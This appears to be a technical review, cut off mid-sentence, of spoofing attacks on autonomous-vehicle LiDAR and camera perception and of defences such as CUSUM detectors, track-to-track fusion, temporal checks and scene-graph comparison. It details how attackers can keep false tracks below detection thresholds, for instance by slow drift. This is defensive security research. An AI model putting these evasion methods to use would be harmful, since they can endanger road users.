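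In the second scene, the ego vehicle follows another car on a motorway at about 25 metres per second, and the tracker already has a precise, well-established track of that car. Such a track should be harder to manipulate because its gate is narrow. Over five frames, or one second, the researchers moved a cluster of about 60 points gradually farther behind the car. The track then showed the car accelerating away, although the real distance hadn't changed. Hallyburton and colleagues expect that adaptive cruise control would speed up and close in on the real car.

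The two scenes were selected, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it would. The study also inferred the collision warning and the change in cruising speed from the tracks, without running a planner or a cruise controller on them. Giving each frustum its own track also simplifies tracking. In dense traffic, the tracker would first have to match each detection to a track, and it might assign some of the false detections to another car.

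A third test did include driving decisions. Hallyburton and colleagues recorded a drive with Apollo in the LGSVL simulator and added false points between the ego vehicle and the car ahead in the recorded LiDAR data. They ran Apollo on the altered recording, then replayed its control commands in the simulator. Apollo detected the false points as a new, nearby object and made an emergency stop in the middle of its lane. They had to work in stages because they couldn't alter the simulator's sensor data in real time. The replay is still informative up to the stop because Apollo's commands matched those of the original run until braking began.

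The Apollo test shows that a false object can make the vehicle brake, but it doesn't test the slow drift of an existing track. A gate protects only existing tracks, and a tracker normally starts a new one for a detection that fits none of them. The researchers had also planned to put false points behind the car ahead, but dropped the plan because Apollo had so little ability to take evasive action. Even with perfect perception data, Apollo barely reacted when they drove a simulated car straight at it.

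### Adding up innovations over time

The innovations in the drift example are all positive. Ordinary noise is positive about half the time, so a test that combines several frames has more to work with than one that judges each frame separately. Bai and colleagues make this precise. They measure how much an attack changes the data with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero only if two probability distributions are identical. Writing z̃ₙ for the innovation in frame n during an attack and zₙ for a normal one, they show that the average divergence over k frames is

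(1/k) Σₙ [ I(z̃₁, …, z̃ₙ₋₁ ; z̃ₙ) + D(z̃ₙ ‖ zₙ) ].

The term I is the mutual information between the past innovations and the current one, which measures how much the past ones help to predict it. An attack can therefore show up only as correlation between innovations over time or as a change in the distribution of individual innovations. The gate tests only for the change in distribution.

One extension sums g over a window of several frames. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) analyses a general version of this detector, with a weight for each frame in the window. In the drift example, however, the five values of g add up to 11.7, which still passes because it is below the 99% threshold of 15.1 for five frames. The sum stays low partly because squaring the innovations removes their signs.

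CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", can keep the signs. One version is

Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + zₖ/σ − 0.5),

with an alarm when C exceeds 4 and a second sum that watches for drift in the other direction. The subtraction of 0.5 pulls the sum back towards zero when there is only noise. In the drift example, C reaches 1.50, 3.12 and then 4.15, so the alarm comes in the third frame. With these settings, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 168 frames, which is less often than the 99% gate rejects a genuine measurement. It catches the drift because it uses the frames together.

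An attacker can respond by moving the car more slowly. At half a metre per frame, C peaks at 1.32 and, ignoring noise, the alarm does not go off. Moving the car 15 metres then takes six seconds instead of three.

CUSUM limits how quickly the false car can change its speed. In the example's filter, a steady acceleration of *a* metres per frame per frame produces a steady innovation of *a*/0.30. Without noise, the gate alone would accept a false acceleration of about 9 metres per second squared, as strong as an emergency stop. With CUSUM added, the attacker can sustain just under 2 metres per second squared, the acceleration of an ordinary car pulling away.

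A real car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared also sets off the same CUSUM alarm in its sixth frame, although none of its innovations fails the gate. The check would therefore raise false alarms in situations where the vehicle most depends on its sensors. Engineers could avoid this by adding acceleration to the filter's state, as the frustum study's tracker does, but the filter would then adapt to a false acceleration as readily as to a real one.

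### When no test on the data can detect the attack

Better statistics can't remove this problem entirely. A detector's alarms depend only on the data it receives, so if those data have the same probability distribution with and without an attack, it will raise alarms equally often in both cases. This applies to CUSUM and neural networks as well as the chi-squared gate.

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, turn this into a theorem and extend it to attacks that are only nearly perfect. Let P be the distribution of all the data the detector receives in normal operation, and Q the distribution under attack. They prove that no detector can do better than random guessing if and only if D(Q ‖ P) = 0. If instead

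D(Q ‖ P) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε²)),

no detector's rate of true alarms can exceed its rate of false alarms by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, a detector with 5% false alarms detects the attack at most 15% of the time. The bound covers the whole history of measurements, so waiting longer doesn't help the defender as long as the attack continues to satisfy it.

They then ask when such an attack could also do serious damage. In their model, the attacker knows the vehicle's dynamics exactly and can replace the camera images and, if necessary, readings from other sensors. The false data describe a vehicle slightly offset from the real one, and the offset grows according to the vehicle's own dynamics. The controller steers the vehicle back to the centre of the lane in the false images, so the detector receives data that look as if they come from a well-controlled car. A controller that corrects errors faster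 makes the attack harder to detect, because it also removes the traces of the attack's start faster.

Khazraei and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a car keeping its lane at 25 metres per second. The attack altered the camera images and the heading sensor, starting with offsets of 1 millimetre and 0.001 radians. At that speed, a heading error of this size moves the car sideways at only 2.5 centimetres per second. The car drifted to one side of the road, and over 1,000 runs neither a chi-squared detector nor a CUSUM detector, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, raised more alarms than before the attack.

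The theorem on damaging attacks requires a system that is unstable without its controller, so that small errors grow, and stable with it. The attacker doesn't always need to know the vehicle's true state. Knowing the dynamics is enough in linear systems and can be enough in nonlinear ones, but there the attacker has to trade damage against the risk of detection, and a good estimate of the state eases that trade-off. In a second simulation, of a balancing pendulum, attacks that relied on such an estimate produced larger innovations as the estimate got worse, while an attack that used no estimate left them at their normal level. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that physical spoofing could alter images in the necessary way, and instead assume that the attacker changes firmware or intercepts messages. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them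 may still be vulnerable.

*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studied a simpler case, a linear system with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter and a failure detector, where the attacker controls some of the sensors. It derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the attacker to destabilise the system without setting off the detector. (According to Mo's web page, the printed proof of one theorem is wrong but the theorem is correct.) *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (Khazraei and Pajic) summarises this line of work as showing that errors can grow without limit undetected only if the system itself is unstable and the compromised sensors measure the directions in which it is unstable.

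Hidden errors can do harm without growing forever. Mo and Sinopoli, in *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks*, calculate how far an attacker can push a system guarded by a chi-squared detector. The harm also depends on where the attack enters. Bai and colleagues prove that a perfectly hidden attack on the control commands can't worsen the filter's estimates. Hou and Sun, in *Performance degradation of stealthy attacks against sensor measurements in vector systems*, find that a perfectly hidden attack on sensor measurements can worsen the estimates, up to a limit that they calculate.

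The control results deal mainly with a system's estimate of its own state, where the defender knows which commands the controller sent. A vehicle tracking another car doesn't know what that car's driver is doing, so its filter has to allow for any ordinary manoeuvre, which makes the attack easier. If false detections follow a path that a real car could drive, with a realistic amount of noise, their innovations match those of a real car on that path. The attacker doesn't need an unstable system for this. Realistic noise is much harder to produce with a laser than with malware in the sensor.

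A defender can still break the theorem's assumptions by obtaining data the attacker can't alter. Khazraei and Pajic show that, in systems with bounded noise, cryptographically authenticating some sensors' messages can keep hidden errors from growing without limit, even if it is done only occasionally. They report a similar result for Kalman filters. But authentication only proves that a message hasn't changed since the sensor signed it, so it doesn't help if a laser spoofed the sensor or malware changed the points before signing.

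An untampered second sensor can also expose the error, but only if it measures the quantity the attacker is changing. If a tracker uses the camera only for an object's direction, the camera innovations stay normal even when the track is 15 metres out of place along the frustum.

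## How far do stronger tests on single objects go?

If the camera supplied a distance as well as a direction, moving an object along the frustum would make the two sensors disagree. Software can estimate that distance from a single image, so a vehicle could track every object separately with each sensor and compare the two positions in space. This method is the simplest serious alternative to comparing whole scene graphs. In tests on recorded traffic, it removed almost every false object, but it also deleted real objects that an attacker had hidden from the LiDAR.

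### A separate score for each sensor

The tests come from *What Would Trojans Do?*, in which Hallyburton and colleagues assume that an attacker can alter the LiDAR's data but nothing else. They propose two defences. The first builds on the score that trackers use to decide whether a track follows a real object. If P_T is the probability that it does and P_F the probability that the track is a false alarm, the score is

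L = log(P_T / P_F), which gives P_T = eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ).

A score of 0 means even odds that the object is real, and a score of 3 means a probability of about 95%. In each frame, a detection close to the predicted position raises the score, and a closer one raises it more. If a sensor detects nothing there, the score changes by log(1 − P_D), where P_D is the chance that this sensor would have detected a real object. With P_D = 0.9, a miss lowers the score by 2.3 points.

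Ordinary fusion adds up the scores from both sensors, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a false object in the LiDAR data adds 3.0 to the total score per frame, while the camera detects nothing and subtracts 2.3. The total still rises by 0.7 per frame, and after ten frames the tracker's estimated probability that the object exists is 99.9%.

The data-asymmetry monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor as well as the total. It declares a track invalid when

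|L_LiDAR − L_camera| ≥ τ.

In the example, the gap grows by 5.3 points per frame, so a threshold of 15 detects the false object in the third frame. At that point, the object's probability based on the total score is still only 89%.

As printed, the rule would also reject real objects. If a real car earns 3.0 points per frame from the LiDAR and 2.0 from the camera, the gap between their totals reaches 15 after 15 frames, even though both sensors detect the car every time. A practical version would have to cap the scores or count only recent frames.

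The monitor also misses frustum attacks. The camera's 2D box still matches the moved object, so both scores keep rising and no gap opens between them.

### Comparing tracks in space

The second defence closes this blind spot by using PGD, a monocular 3D detector, to produce 3D boxes from camera images alone. Separate Kalman filters track objects for each sensor. The software pairs LiDAR tracks with camera tracks by assignment and merges each pair. Hallyburton and colleagues call this track-to-track fusion.

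The merging step uses covariance intersection, a formula for combining two estimates whose errors may be related. With P_L and P_C as the covariances of the LiDAR and camera tracks, the merged covariance P satisfies

P⁻¹ = wP_L⁻¹ + (1 − w)P_C⁻¹.

Engineers usually choose the weight w, between 0 and 1, that makes the merged uncertainty smallest. If the LiDAR track is more precise in every direction, w is 1 and the merged track is the LiDAR track. The camera can then block a LiDAR track that is too far from the camera track, but it doesn't pull an accepted one back towards the true position. If an attack shifts the LiDAR track by a small enough distance to pass the pairing step, the merged track shifts by the same distance.

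Hallyburton and colleagues tested both defences on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes, using 5,400 frames from each dataset. They compared the defences with a LiDAR-only vehicle and with ordinary fusion, which pairs 3D LiDAR boxes with 2D camera boxes. They judged safety using responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formulas for the minimum safe distance between vehicles. The table gives the share of scenes that the attack made look more dangerous than they were, with KITTI first and nuScenes second. The replay attacks feed the vehicle old LiDAR data, in the original order or backwards.

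| Attack on the LiDAR data | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Fused 3D tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% | 25% / 22% | 3% / 2% |
| Forward replay | 33% / 31% | 44% / 31% | 28% / 17% | 8% / 2% |
| Reverse replay | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% | 17% / 14% | 14% / 2% |
| Frustum translation | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% | 35% / 41% | 0% / 1% |

The paper's introduction is more optimistic than its table, which is the better guide. The introduction gives a success rate under 20% for false-object attacks against the monitor, but the table lists 25% and 22%. It also puts safety-critical incidents with fused tracks at under 5% across all attacks, but the two replay attacks reached 8% and 14% on KITTI.

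Even so, fused 3D tracks did far better than anything else in the comparison. Zero failures in 36 scenes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, but the nuScenes result supports the 0% figure. The monitor's partial success against frustum translation is more surprising. Perhaps the LiDAR detector gave the moved cars boxes of ordinary size, whose projections no longer matched the camera's boxes well.

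These attackers weren't adaptive. They used fixed settings and didn't try to stay close to the camera's distance estimate. In the frustum case that Hallyburton and colleagues illustrate, the false track heads straight for the ego vehicle, so the two sensors' readings soon differ widely. The results provide little evidence about an attacker who moves a car by only a few metres.

### Added or erased?

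The safety test counted only errors in which a safe scene looks dangerous. Hallyburton and colleagues note that the opposite error, a dangerous scene that looks safe, needs testing in a simulator. An attack that erases a car from the LiDAR data therefore appears harmless in this test. Its effect shows in the number of real objects without a track. The next table gives the increase in that number per frame, compared with the same vehicle without an attack.

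| Attack and dataset | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Fused 3D tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object removal, KITTI | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Object removal, nuScenes | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Frustum translation, KITTI | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Frustum translation, nuScenes | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

With ordinary fusion on KITTI, the camera makes up for most of what the attacker erases. Both defences lose nearly all of that benefit, and the vehicle ends up almost as blind as one without a camera. (Missed tracks on nuScenes were high even without an attack, so the KITTI figures are easier to interpret.)

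The reason is that when one sensor detects an object and the other doesn't, the attacker may have either added a false object to the first sensor's data or erased a real one from the second's. The two defences always assume the object is false and delete it. An attacker who knows this can erase a pedestrian from the LiDAR data alone, and the defence will then discard the camera's detection of the pedestrian.

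The opposite rule, keeping every object that either sensor reports, lets any phantom stop the vehicle. Weighing the costs doesn't help much. If p is the probability that the object is real, braking is worthwhile when

p · C_collision > (1 − p) · C_stop.

If a collision is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake whenever p, the probability that the object is real, exceeds about 2%. It would then brake at nearly every disagreement between the sensors, which helps an attacker who wants it to stop. Slowing down and keeping the object as "unconfirmed" would reduce the harm from both missed objects and false ones, without determining which sensor is right.

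Translation leaves slightly more evidence, because it produces two unmatched tracks in the same direction, one from the camera at the true distance and one from the LiDAR at the false distance. Fused tracking deletes both. A rule that checked for such pairs could at least show that something is there, even if it couldn't show which distance is correct. Hallyburton and colleagues suggest using data from around the object to recognise a translation, but leave this to future work.

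They also report that in normal driving, without an attack, fused tracking misses somewhat more real objects than the other designs, and they call this a remaining concern.

### Using an object's history

An object's past might settle which reading is correct. Real cars don't appear from nowhere a few metres ahead, and they don't vanish.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents a test called 3D-TC2 based on this idea. A network uses the previous 20 LiDAR frames to predict an overhead map of the road, with a class such as "vehicle" or "background" for each cell. The software then places the current frame's detections on this map and flags a detected car as a possible fake if most of the cells under it are not classed as "vehicle". The prototype runs at about 41 frames per second.

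*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses LiDAR points instead of boxes because detectors often draw poor boxes around small objects. It estimates how each point is moving, shifts the points from about ten earlier frames to where they should be now, and overlays the new frame. It then groups nearby points into clusters and keeps only those made up entirely of new points, which match nothing in the earlier frames.

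Cho and colleagues compared the two methods with CARLO, the earlier check for laser points behind an object. The false-alarm column shows the share of unaltered frames that each method flagged, and the other columns show the share of fakes it caught. Each fake consisted of up to 200 injected points.

| Method | False alarms | Fake cars | Fake cyclists | Fake pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
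| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

SECOND, like PointPillars, is a LiDAR detector. CARLO's results are close to chance. The 95% for fake cyclists with PointPillars is probably misleading, because the test seems to flag nearly all cyclists, real or fake. In unaltered data, You and colleagues found that the prediction network labelled fewer than 10% of the cells under cyclists' boxes as "cyclist".

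ADoPT is clearly the best of these, though not yet practical. At ten frames per second, its 4.5% false alarm rate per frame produces about one false alarm every two seconds. It also took 2.1 seconds to respond. Cho and colleagues cut that to 0.7 seconds, but accuracy fell to about 87% of its original level.

A more basic problem is that both studies tested fakes that last a single frame. If a fake lasts longer, as it usually must to affect the vehicle's driving, its earlier frames become its history. Cho and colleagues propose deleting the false points as soon as the method finds them, so that no false history builds up. But a single miss is enough to start a false history, and if the method catches a fake car in 97.2% of frames and its misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 32 frames is 60%. Deletion could also hide a real car that suddenly comes into view from behind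 a lorry, because the method would delete the car's history along with its points.

Newer benchmarks such as *ATLAS* (2026) are better suited to testing this. *ATLAS* alternates clean and attacked stretches of 32 frames, about 3.2 seconds each, for both injected and removed objects. This length matches how long existing laser equipment can sustain an attack and the longest memory of current multi-frame detectors.

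Hidden objects remain difficult to detect. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to detect a car that disappears abruptly, but not one hidden since before it came into range. Both methods would also be unlikely to flag a real car whose perceived position drifts slowly away from its true one, since the car has a genuine history and appears to move plausibly.

### Does it move like a car?

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks an object's class against its motion. It is designed for attacks on cameras that make a detector mistake one kind of object for another. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, receives only the object's 2D boxes over time and predicts its class. If the detector labels an object a person but its boxes move like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Its false alarm rate is about 5%.

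The evaluation of PercepGuard includes adaptive attackers, who know the network and try to change the class and the bounding boxes together. When these attackers used a 60-by-60-pixel patch in a 416-by-416 image, PercepGuard caught 85.67% of the attacks on real driving video. It caught only 42.35% when they could alter everything except the sky.

Man and colleagues then added two inputs, the ego vehicle's speed and the object's relative velocity. Detection of the patch attacks rose to 99.35%, but this test used simulated data, so the extra inputs may not account for all of the gain. Detection was 97.88% when the attacker also controlled the LiDAR, 85.26% when the attacker controlled the camera and the speed sensor, and 72.74% when the attacker controlled all three. In road tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

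PercepGuard wouldn't notice a frustum attack on the LiDAR, because the object is still a car and its camera boxes haven't changed. But the results contain a useful hint. Man and colleagues explain the small effect of compromising the LiDAR by noting that a box's change in size already reveals relative motion. In the pinhole model, an object of height H at distance Z has an image height of h = fH/Z. Between two moments, therefore,

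Z₂/Z₁ = h₁/h₂.

If an attacker makes a car drift from 20 to 35 metres in the LiDAR data, the car's height in the camera image should shrink to 57% of its original value. The real car hasn't moved away, so its image doesn't shrink. This comparison doesn't require knowing the car's size or true distance, and it works against the slow drift that passes a chi-squared gate. It fails if the attacker multiplies every distance to the car by the same factor from the first sighting, because the ratios between the distances still match the camera images.

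*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a broader test based on image motion. The software finds distinctive points in successive images, estimates the points' positions in space and predicts where they should appear next. A phantom obstacle with a false distance makes these predictions wrong. When an obstacle disappears, the software predicts where its box should be and checks whether the same image points are still there. If they are, the object is probably still on the road.

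PhyScout has separate rules for added and erased objects, which the two fusion defences lack. It can tell them apart because it trusts the camera images. Xu and colleagues report that it detected every attack they tried, in under 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. They ran most of those attacks in a simulator by changing Apollo's obstacle reports directly, leaving the images intact, and they chose the alarm thresholds from experiments with the same kinds of attack. The results are promising, but they don't establish how often PhyScout would raise false alarms in varied traffic. Image motion also can't reveal the distance to a car that keeps a constant gap ahead of the ego vehicle, because the car looks the same from frame to frame whatever the gap is.

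### How accurately can one camera measure distance?

To check an object's distance at first sight, or at a constant gap, the camera needs an estimate from a single image. The usual geometric formula is the pinhole equation turned round:

Z = fH/h.

The software measures h in the image but has to estimate H from the object's appearance. A 5% error in H becomes a 5% error in the distance, which is 1 metre at 20 metres and 2 metres at 40. Averaging over repeated frames may not remove the error, because the software is likely to misjudge the same van in the same direction each time.

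Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, found another error in this formula. Even with perfect inputs, it gives the distance to the nearest part of the object, while a 3D box is located by its centre. They correct it to

Z = fH/h + (L/2)|sin γ| + (W/2)|cos γ|,

where L and W are the object's length and width and γ is its heading. For a 4.5-metre car seen from behind, the correction is 2.25 metres. (Their text swaps the descriptions of the end-on and sideways cases, but the formula is right.) For a 16-metre lorry it is 8 metres, so a security check that compared the uncorrected distance with the centre of a LiDAR box could take an ordinary lorry for a translation attack.

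With this correction and a better-trained network, Zhang and colleagues achieved the best results on the KITTI leaderboard among methods that use no extra training data. Their average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, is 30.34 out of 100 for easy cars and 17.84 for hard ones. The scores are low partly because a detection counts only if its 3D IoU is at least 0.7. A 4.5-metre box that is otherwise perfect fails if it is more than 0.8 metres too far forward or back, which is 2% of the distance to a car 40 metres away. A defender looking for a 15-metre move needs much less accuracy.

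General-purpose depth models, which estimate a distance for every pixel, are less consistent. *FoundationGeo* (2026) tests several on datasets they weren't trained on. MoGe-2, a strong recent model, had an average error of 18.1% on KITTI, and only 62.9% of its estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. These figures also cover road and buildings, so they can hide worse errors on vehicles. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) found that an older depth model estimated depth poorly for cars beyond about 20 metres, even though its training data overlapped with the test set.

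Given these errors, the next table shows how far an attacker could move an object in either direction without setting off the alarm. It assumes that the camera's errors are Gaussian and that the check accepts 99% of genuine objects.

| True distance | Camera error of 5% | Camera error of 10% | Camera error of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.6 m | 5.2 m | 10.3 m |
| 40 m | 5.2 m | 10.3 m | 20.6 m |
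| 60 m | 7.7 m | 15.5 m | 30.9 m |

The looser ground-contact and size tests let an attacker move an object at 20 metres by 7 to 15 metres. Comparing distances allows less movement than that when the monocular estimate has an error (one standard deviation) of 5% or 10%, but it does no better at 20%. This isn't surprising, since monocular estimates rely on much the same cues as those tests.

The camera depth estimate also has to be independent of the LiDAR. Some driving systems, such as *DrivingDepth* (2026), feed LiDAR points into the depth network to improve its accuracy, so an attacker who moves those points may also change the supposedly camera-based estimate. Attackers can also target the camera itself, as the optical attacks on depth estimators in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) illustrate.

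Whether checking relations between objects could work better than testing single objects depends on the kind of error. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metric depth, in real units, from relative depth, which may be wrong by a common scale factor but preserves the order of objects and the proportions between their distances. For instance, a wrong assumption about the camera's focal length can stretch every distance in the image by the same factor, which leaves the ratio of two objects' distances unchanged.

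Taking the ratio of two objects' distances cancels the scale error they share, but not the errors specific to each object. Let a be the standard deviation of the shared error and s that of the object-specific errors, both as percentages. For small errors, the variance is a² + s² for a single distance and 2s² for a ratio, so ratios are more precise only when a is larger than s. Comparing distances directly is probably simpler and better with a well-calibrated camera and a detector trained on similar roads, but relations between objects may work better with an unfamiliar camera.

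A defender can remove the shared error without building a graph. The software divides each object's LiDAR distance by its camera distance, takes the median of these ratios over the scene, and looks for objects whose ratios deviate from it. An attacker who moves one car out of ten hardly changes the median. This test already uses more than one object at a time, and a graph check has to outperform it too.

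## How are scene graphs from two sensors built and compared?

The median test uses the other objects in a scene only to correct the scale of the camera's distances. A scene graph also records where the objects are relative to one another. Hallyburton and Pajic proposed in 2025 that a vehicle build one graph from its camera and another from its LiDAR, then look for relations that differ between the two. If an attacker moves a van along its frustum in the LiDAR data, the van still lines up with its box in the image. But the LiDAR data may now place it behind a truck that is clearly farther away than the van in the image.

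This approach is called neuro-symbolic because neural networks find the objects and explicit rules then work with named objects and relations. A scene graph is a pair G = (V, E). Each node in V is an object with a class and a bounding box. Each edge in E is a triplet of subject, predicate and object, such as (van, close to, bicycle), where the predicate names the relation.

### The LiDAR graph

An ordinary detector finds boxes in the LiDAR data. Because these boxes have positions in space, hand-written functions can use simple geometry to test pairs of them for seven relations: front of, left of, occluding, following, far from, close to and next to.

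Some of these relations have a complement, which expresses the same fact with the two objects swapped. If the van is left of the truck, the truck is right of the van, so the graph needs only one of the two edges. Hallyburton and Pajic call a graph "reduced" when it leaves out the redundant edges. "Close to", "far from" and "next to" are their own complements. A scene with n objects has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to test, which is 6 for four objects and 190 for twenty.

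The paper names the functions but gives no thresholds, so it doesn't define how near "close to" is. Thresholds affect which relations get a label. *Retrieve-to-Localize* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2026) defines exact directions for its set of 108,811 questions and answers about LiDAR scenes. One object is in front of another only if it is at least three times as far forward of it as it is to the side, and the other three directions work the same way. Each direction then covers about 37 degrees, which leaves 59% of the circle without a label. For example, a bicycle 3 metres forward of a van and 2 metres to its right is labelled neither "in front of" nor "to the right of" the van.

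NuScenes-QA, an older dataset, divides directions into six broad sectors. Park and colleagues object that a small shift near a boundary can then change the label. In a security check, this would change an edge even without an attack. Their own rule reduces this problem but leaves many pairs without a direction to compare.

The same relation word can also mean different things in the two graphs. Under Park and colleagues' rule, a truck farther up the road is "in front of" a van. Someone describing a photograph would more likely say the van is in front of the truck, because the van is nearer to the viewer and may hide part of the truck. If the LiDAR functions and the camera model followed opposite conventions, all their front-and-behind edges would disagree even without an attack.

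For reasons like this, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that any interface between a neural network and symbolic software specify its vocabulary, coordinate system and units. Another solution is to store numbers instead of words. *NuScenes-SpatialQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, gives each edge a distance, a forward offset, a sideways offset and a bearing. Software could compare these values within a tolerance if the camera side could supply them too.

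### The camera graph

A 2D box doesn't show how far away an object is, so the geometric functions can't use it. Hallyburton and Pajic instead gave the camera image to a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, with the instruction "Build a scene graph from this image." The model returned a list of triplets.

The paper doesn't name the model, and its account of the model's vocabulary is not entirely clear. The main text says the predicates belong to a fixed set of relations. Elsewhere, the paper lists the unlimited range of possible outputs as a weakness of such models, and a caption says the model's nodes and edges differ in type from the rule-based ones. If the model outputs "parked beside", this has to be translated into "next to" before a program can compare the graphs, but the paper doesn't describe such a step.

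Vision-language models also need a lot of memory and computing power, so Hallyburton and Pajic plan to train smaller models that only generate scene graphs. They show the output of an existing model of this kind, EGTR.

Im, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *EGTR*, build on DETR, a detector that starts with a fixed number of candidate objects, each represented by a vector. The candidates exchange information through a mechanism called self-attention before the detector settles on its boxes. In each layer, the network computes

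A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

where Q and K contain two different vectors for each candidate, called its query and its key, and d is the length of these vectors. The entry Aᵢⱼ measures how strongly candidate i draws on candidate j. When Im and colleagues connected the candidates with high values in a trained detector, the result already looked like a plausible graph of related objects.

EGTR uses this by-product. For each ordered pair of candidates i and j, it joins the query vector of i, treated as the subject of a possible relation, with the key vector of j, treated as the object. It does this in every layer, adds up the results across layers with learned weights, and passes the sum to a small classifier. The classifier scores each type of relation separately from 0 to 1, so one pair can have several relations. With 200 candidates, it scores 40,000 pairs.

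Finding the relations takes little extra computation because the detector has to find the objects anyway. Im and colleagues report that EGTR was faster and had fewer parameters than the other models they compared. EGTR is also useful for a security check because it gives every node a box, whereas a vision-language model may return only the word "van".

However, Im and colleagues trained and tested EGTR on Visual Genome and Open Images, two collections of everyday photographs. *Hazard-Aware Traffic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) argues that general-purpose scene graphs can't describe traffic, and notes that models tend to favour frequent, simple relations such as "on". An edge such as (car, on, road) is correct but doesn't help find a moved car. Graphs designed for driving are more suitable. *GraphPilot* (2025), for instance, limits the edges between road users to relations of proximity, direction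 and sideways position.

Hallyburton and Pajic have begun to build their own training data by running their geometric functions on scenes from nuScenes and CARLA, a driving simulator. A camera model trained on these labels would learn the same definitions the LiDAR side uses, which would largely solve the vocabulary problem.

### Why an image contains depth relations

A single image doesn't determine how far away an object is, but it often shows which of two objects is farther. In an invented scene on a flat road, a car is 10 metres away, a van 25 metres, a bicycle 28 and a truck 45. The camera is again 1.65 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

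Occlusion is the most direct clue to which object is nearer. If the van hides part of the truck, the van is nearer, regardless of the vehicles' sizes or the camera used. This works only for objects that overlap in the image.

The other cases use the point where the object touches the road. By the pinhole formula, an object standing on the road at distance Z touches it fh/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and h is its height above the road.

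| Object | Distance | Point of contact, below the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 m | 165 pixels |
| Van | 25 m | 66 pixels |
| Bicycle | 28 m | 59 pixels |
| Truck | 45 m | 37 pixels |

The nearer of two objects touches the road lower in the image. This order doesn't depend on the camera's focal length or height, although a hill can change it. If the van were 50 metres away, its wheels would be 33 pixels below the horizon, which is higher in the image than the truck's wheels.

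Once a model has recognised the objects, their relative size helps show which is farther away. A van 2.2 metres high at 25 metres is 88 pixels high in the image, and a truck 4 metres high at 45 metres is 89. The two look about equally tall, and since trucks are usually taller than vans, the truck is probably farther away. Lane markings and shadows also give clues, as does a pedestrian crossing that one vehicle has passed and the other hasn't reached.

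These clues explain why the image contains the information, but they don't show that a vision-language model uses it. The model might instead place the bicycle nearer than the truck because most photographs show them that way.

### Checking each graph separately

In the proposed check, software first examines each graph for relations that make no sense, then compares the graphs. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest two ways to do the first step.

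One approach uses common-sense knowledge in the form of knowledge graph embeddings, which are vectors learned from a large collection of facts. Software can use them to score how plausible a triplet is. For example, (pedestrian, next to, car) should get a high score and (truck, on top of, bicycle) a low one.

The other uses logical constraints. If the car is nearer than the van and the van is nearer than the truck, the car must be nearer than the truck. No two objects can be both close together and far apart. According to the abstract of the talk *Towards Graph-Based Neuro-Symbolic Logic Reasoning to Improve AI Applications (Lightning Talk)*, learned scene-graph generators give little or no guarantee of meeting such constraints. This stage could therefore catch real mistakes in the camera graph.

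Checking a graph for internal consistency is much less useful against a moved LiDAR object. The geometric functions derive every relation from one set of coordinates, so the front-and-behind edges are consistent wherever the attacker puts the van. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that two graphs can each be internally consistent and still contradict each other. Physical constraints might do better. If the attacker moves the van to twice its original distance, it would have to be 4.4 metres high to fill the same camera box, and a LiDAR shouldn't receive echoes from a van completely hidden behind a truck.

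Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025), in *Abstract Scene Graphs*, have implemented a similar check, though for a vehicle's own behaviour and not for tampering. They write each driving rule as a small graph with conditions attached. One rule requires a car leaving a parking bay to stay at least 15 metres from the next vehicle coming from behind. The software searches the current scene graph for a part with the same structure, then tests the conditions on it. This search is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and Saxena and colleagues say this limits their method's use in a moving vehicle.

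Neither form of the common-sense stage features in Hallyburton and Pajic's experiments. They leave its implementation to future work.

### Matching nodes and comparing edges

The second stage compares the graphs. It first matches their nodes, so that the van in the camera's graph corresponds to the van in the LiDAR's graph. The ordinary assignment of boxes in the image could do this. A frustum attack would even make the matching easier, because the attacker deliberately keeps the moved van matched to its camera box.

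Let m(i) be the LiDAR node matched to camera node i, and let r be the relation between two nodes in the camera graph C or the LiDAR graph L. The edge between i and j is inconsistent if

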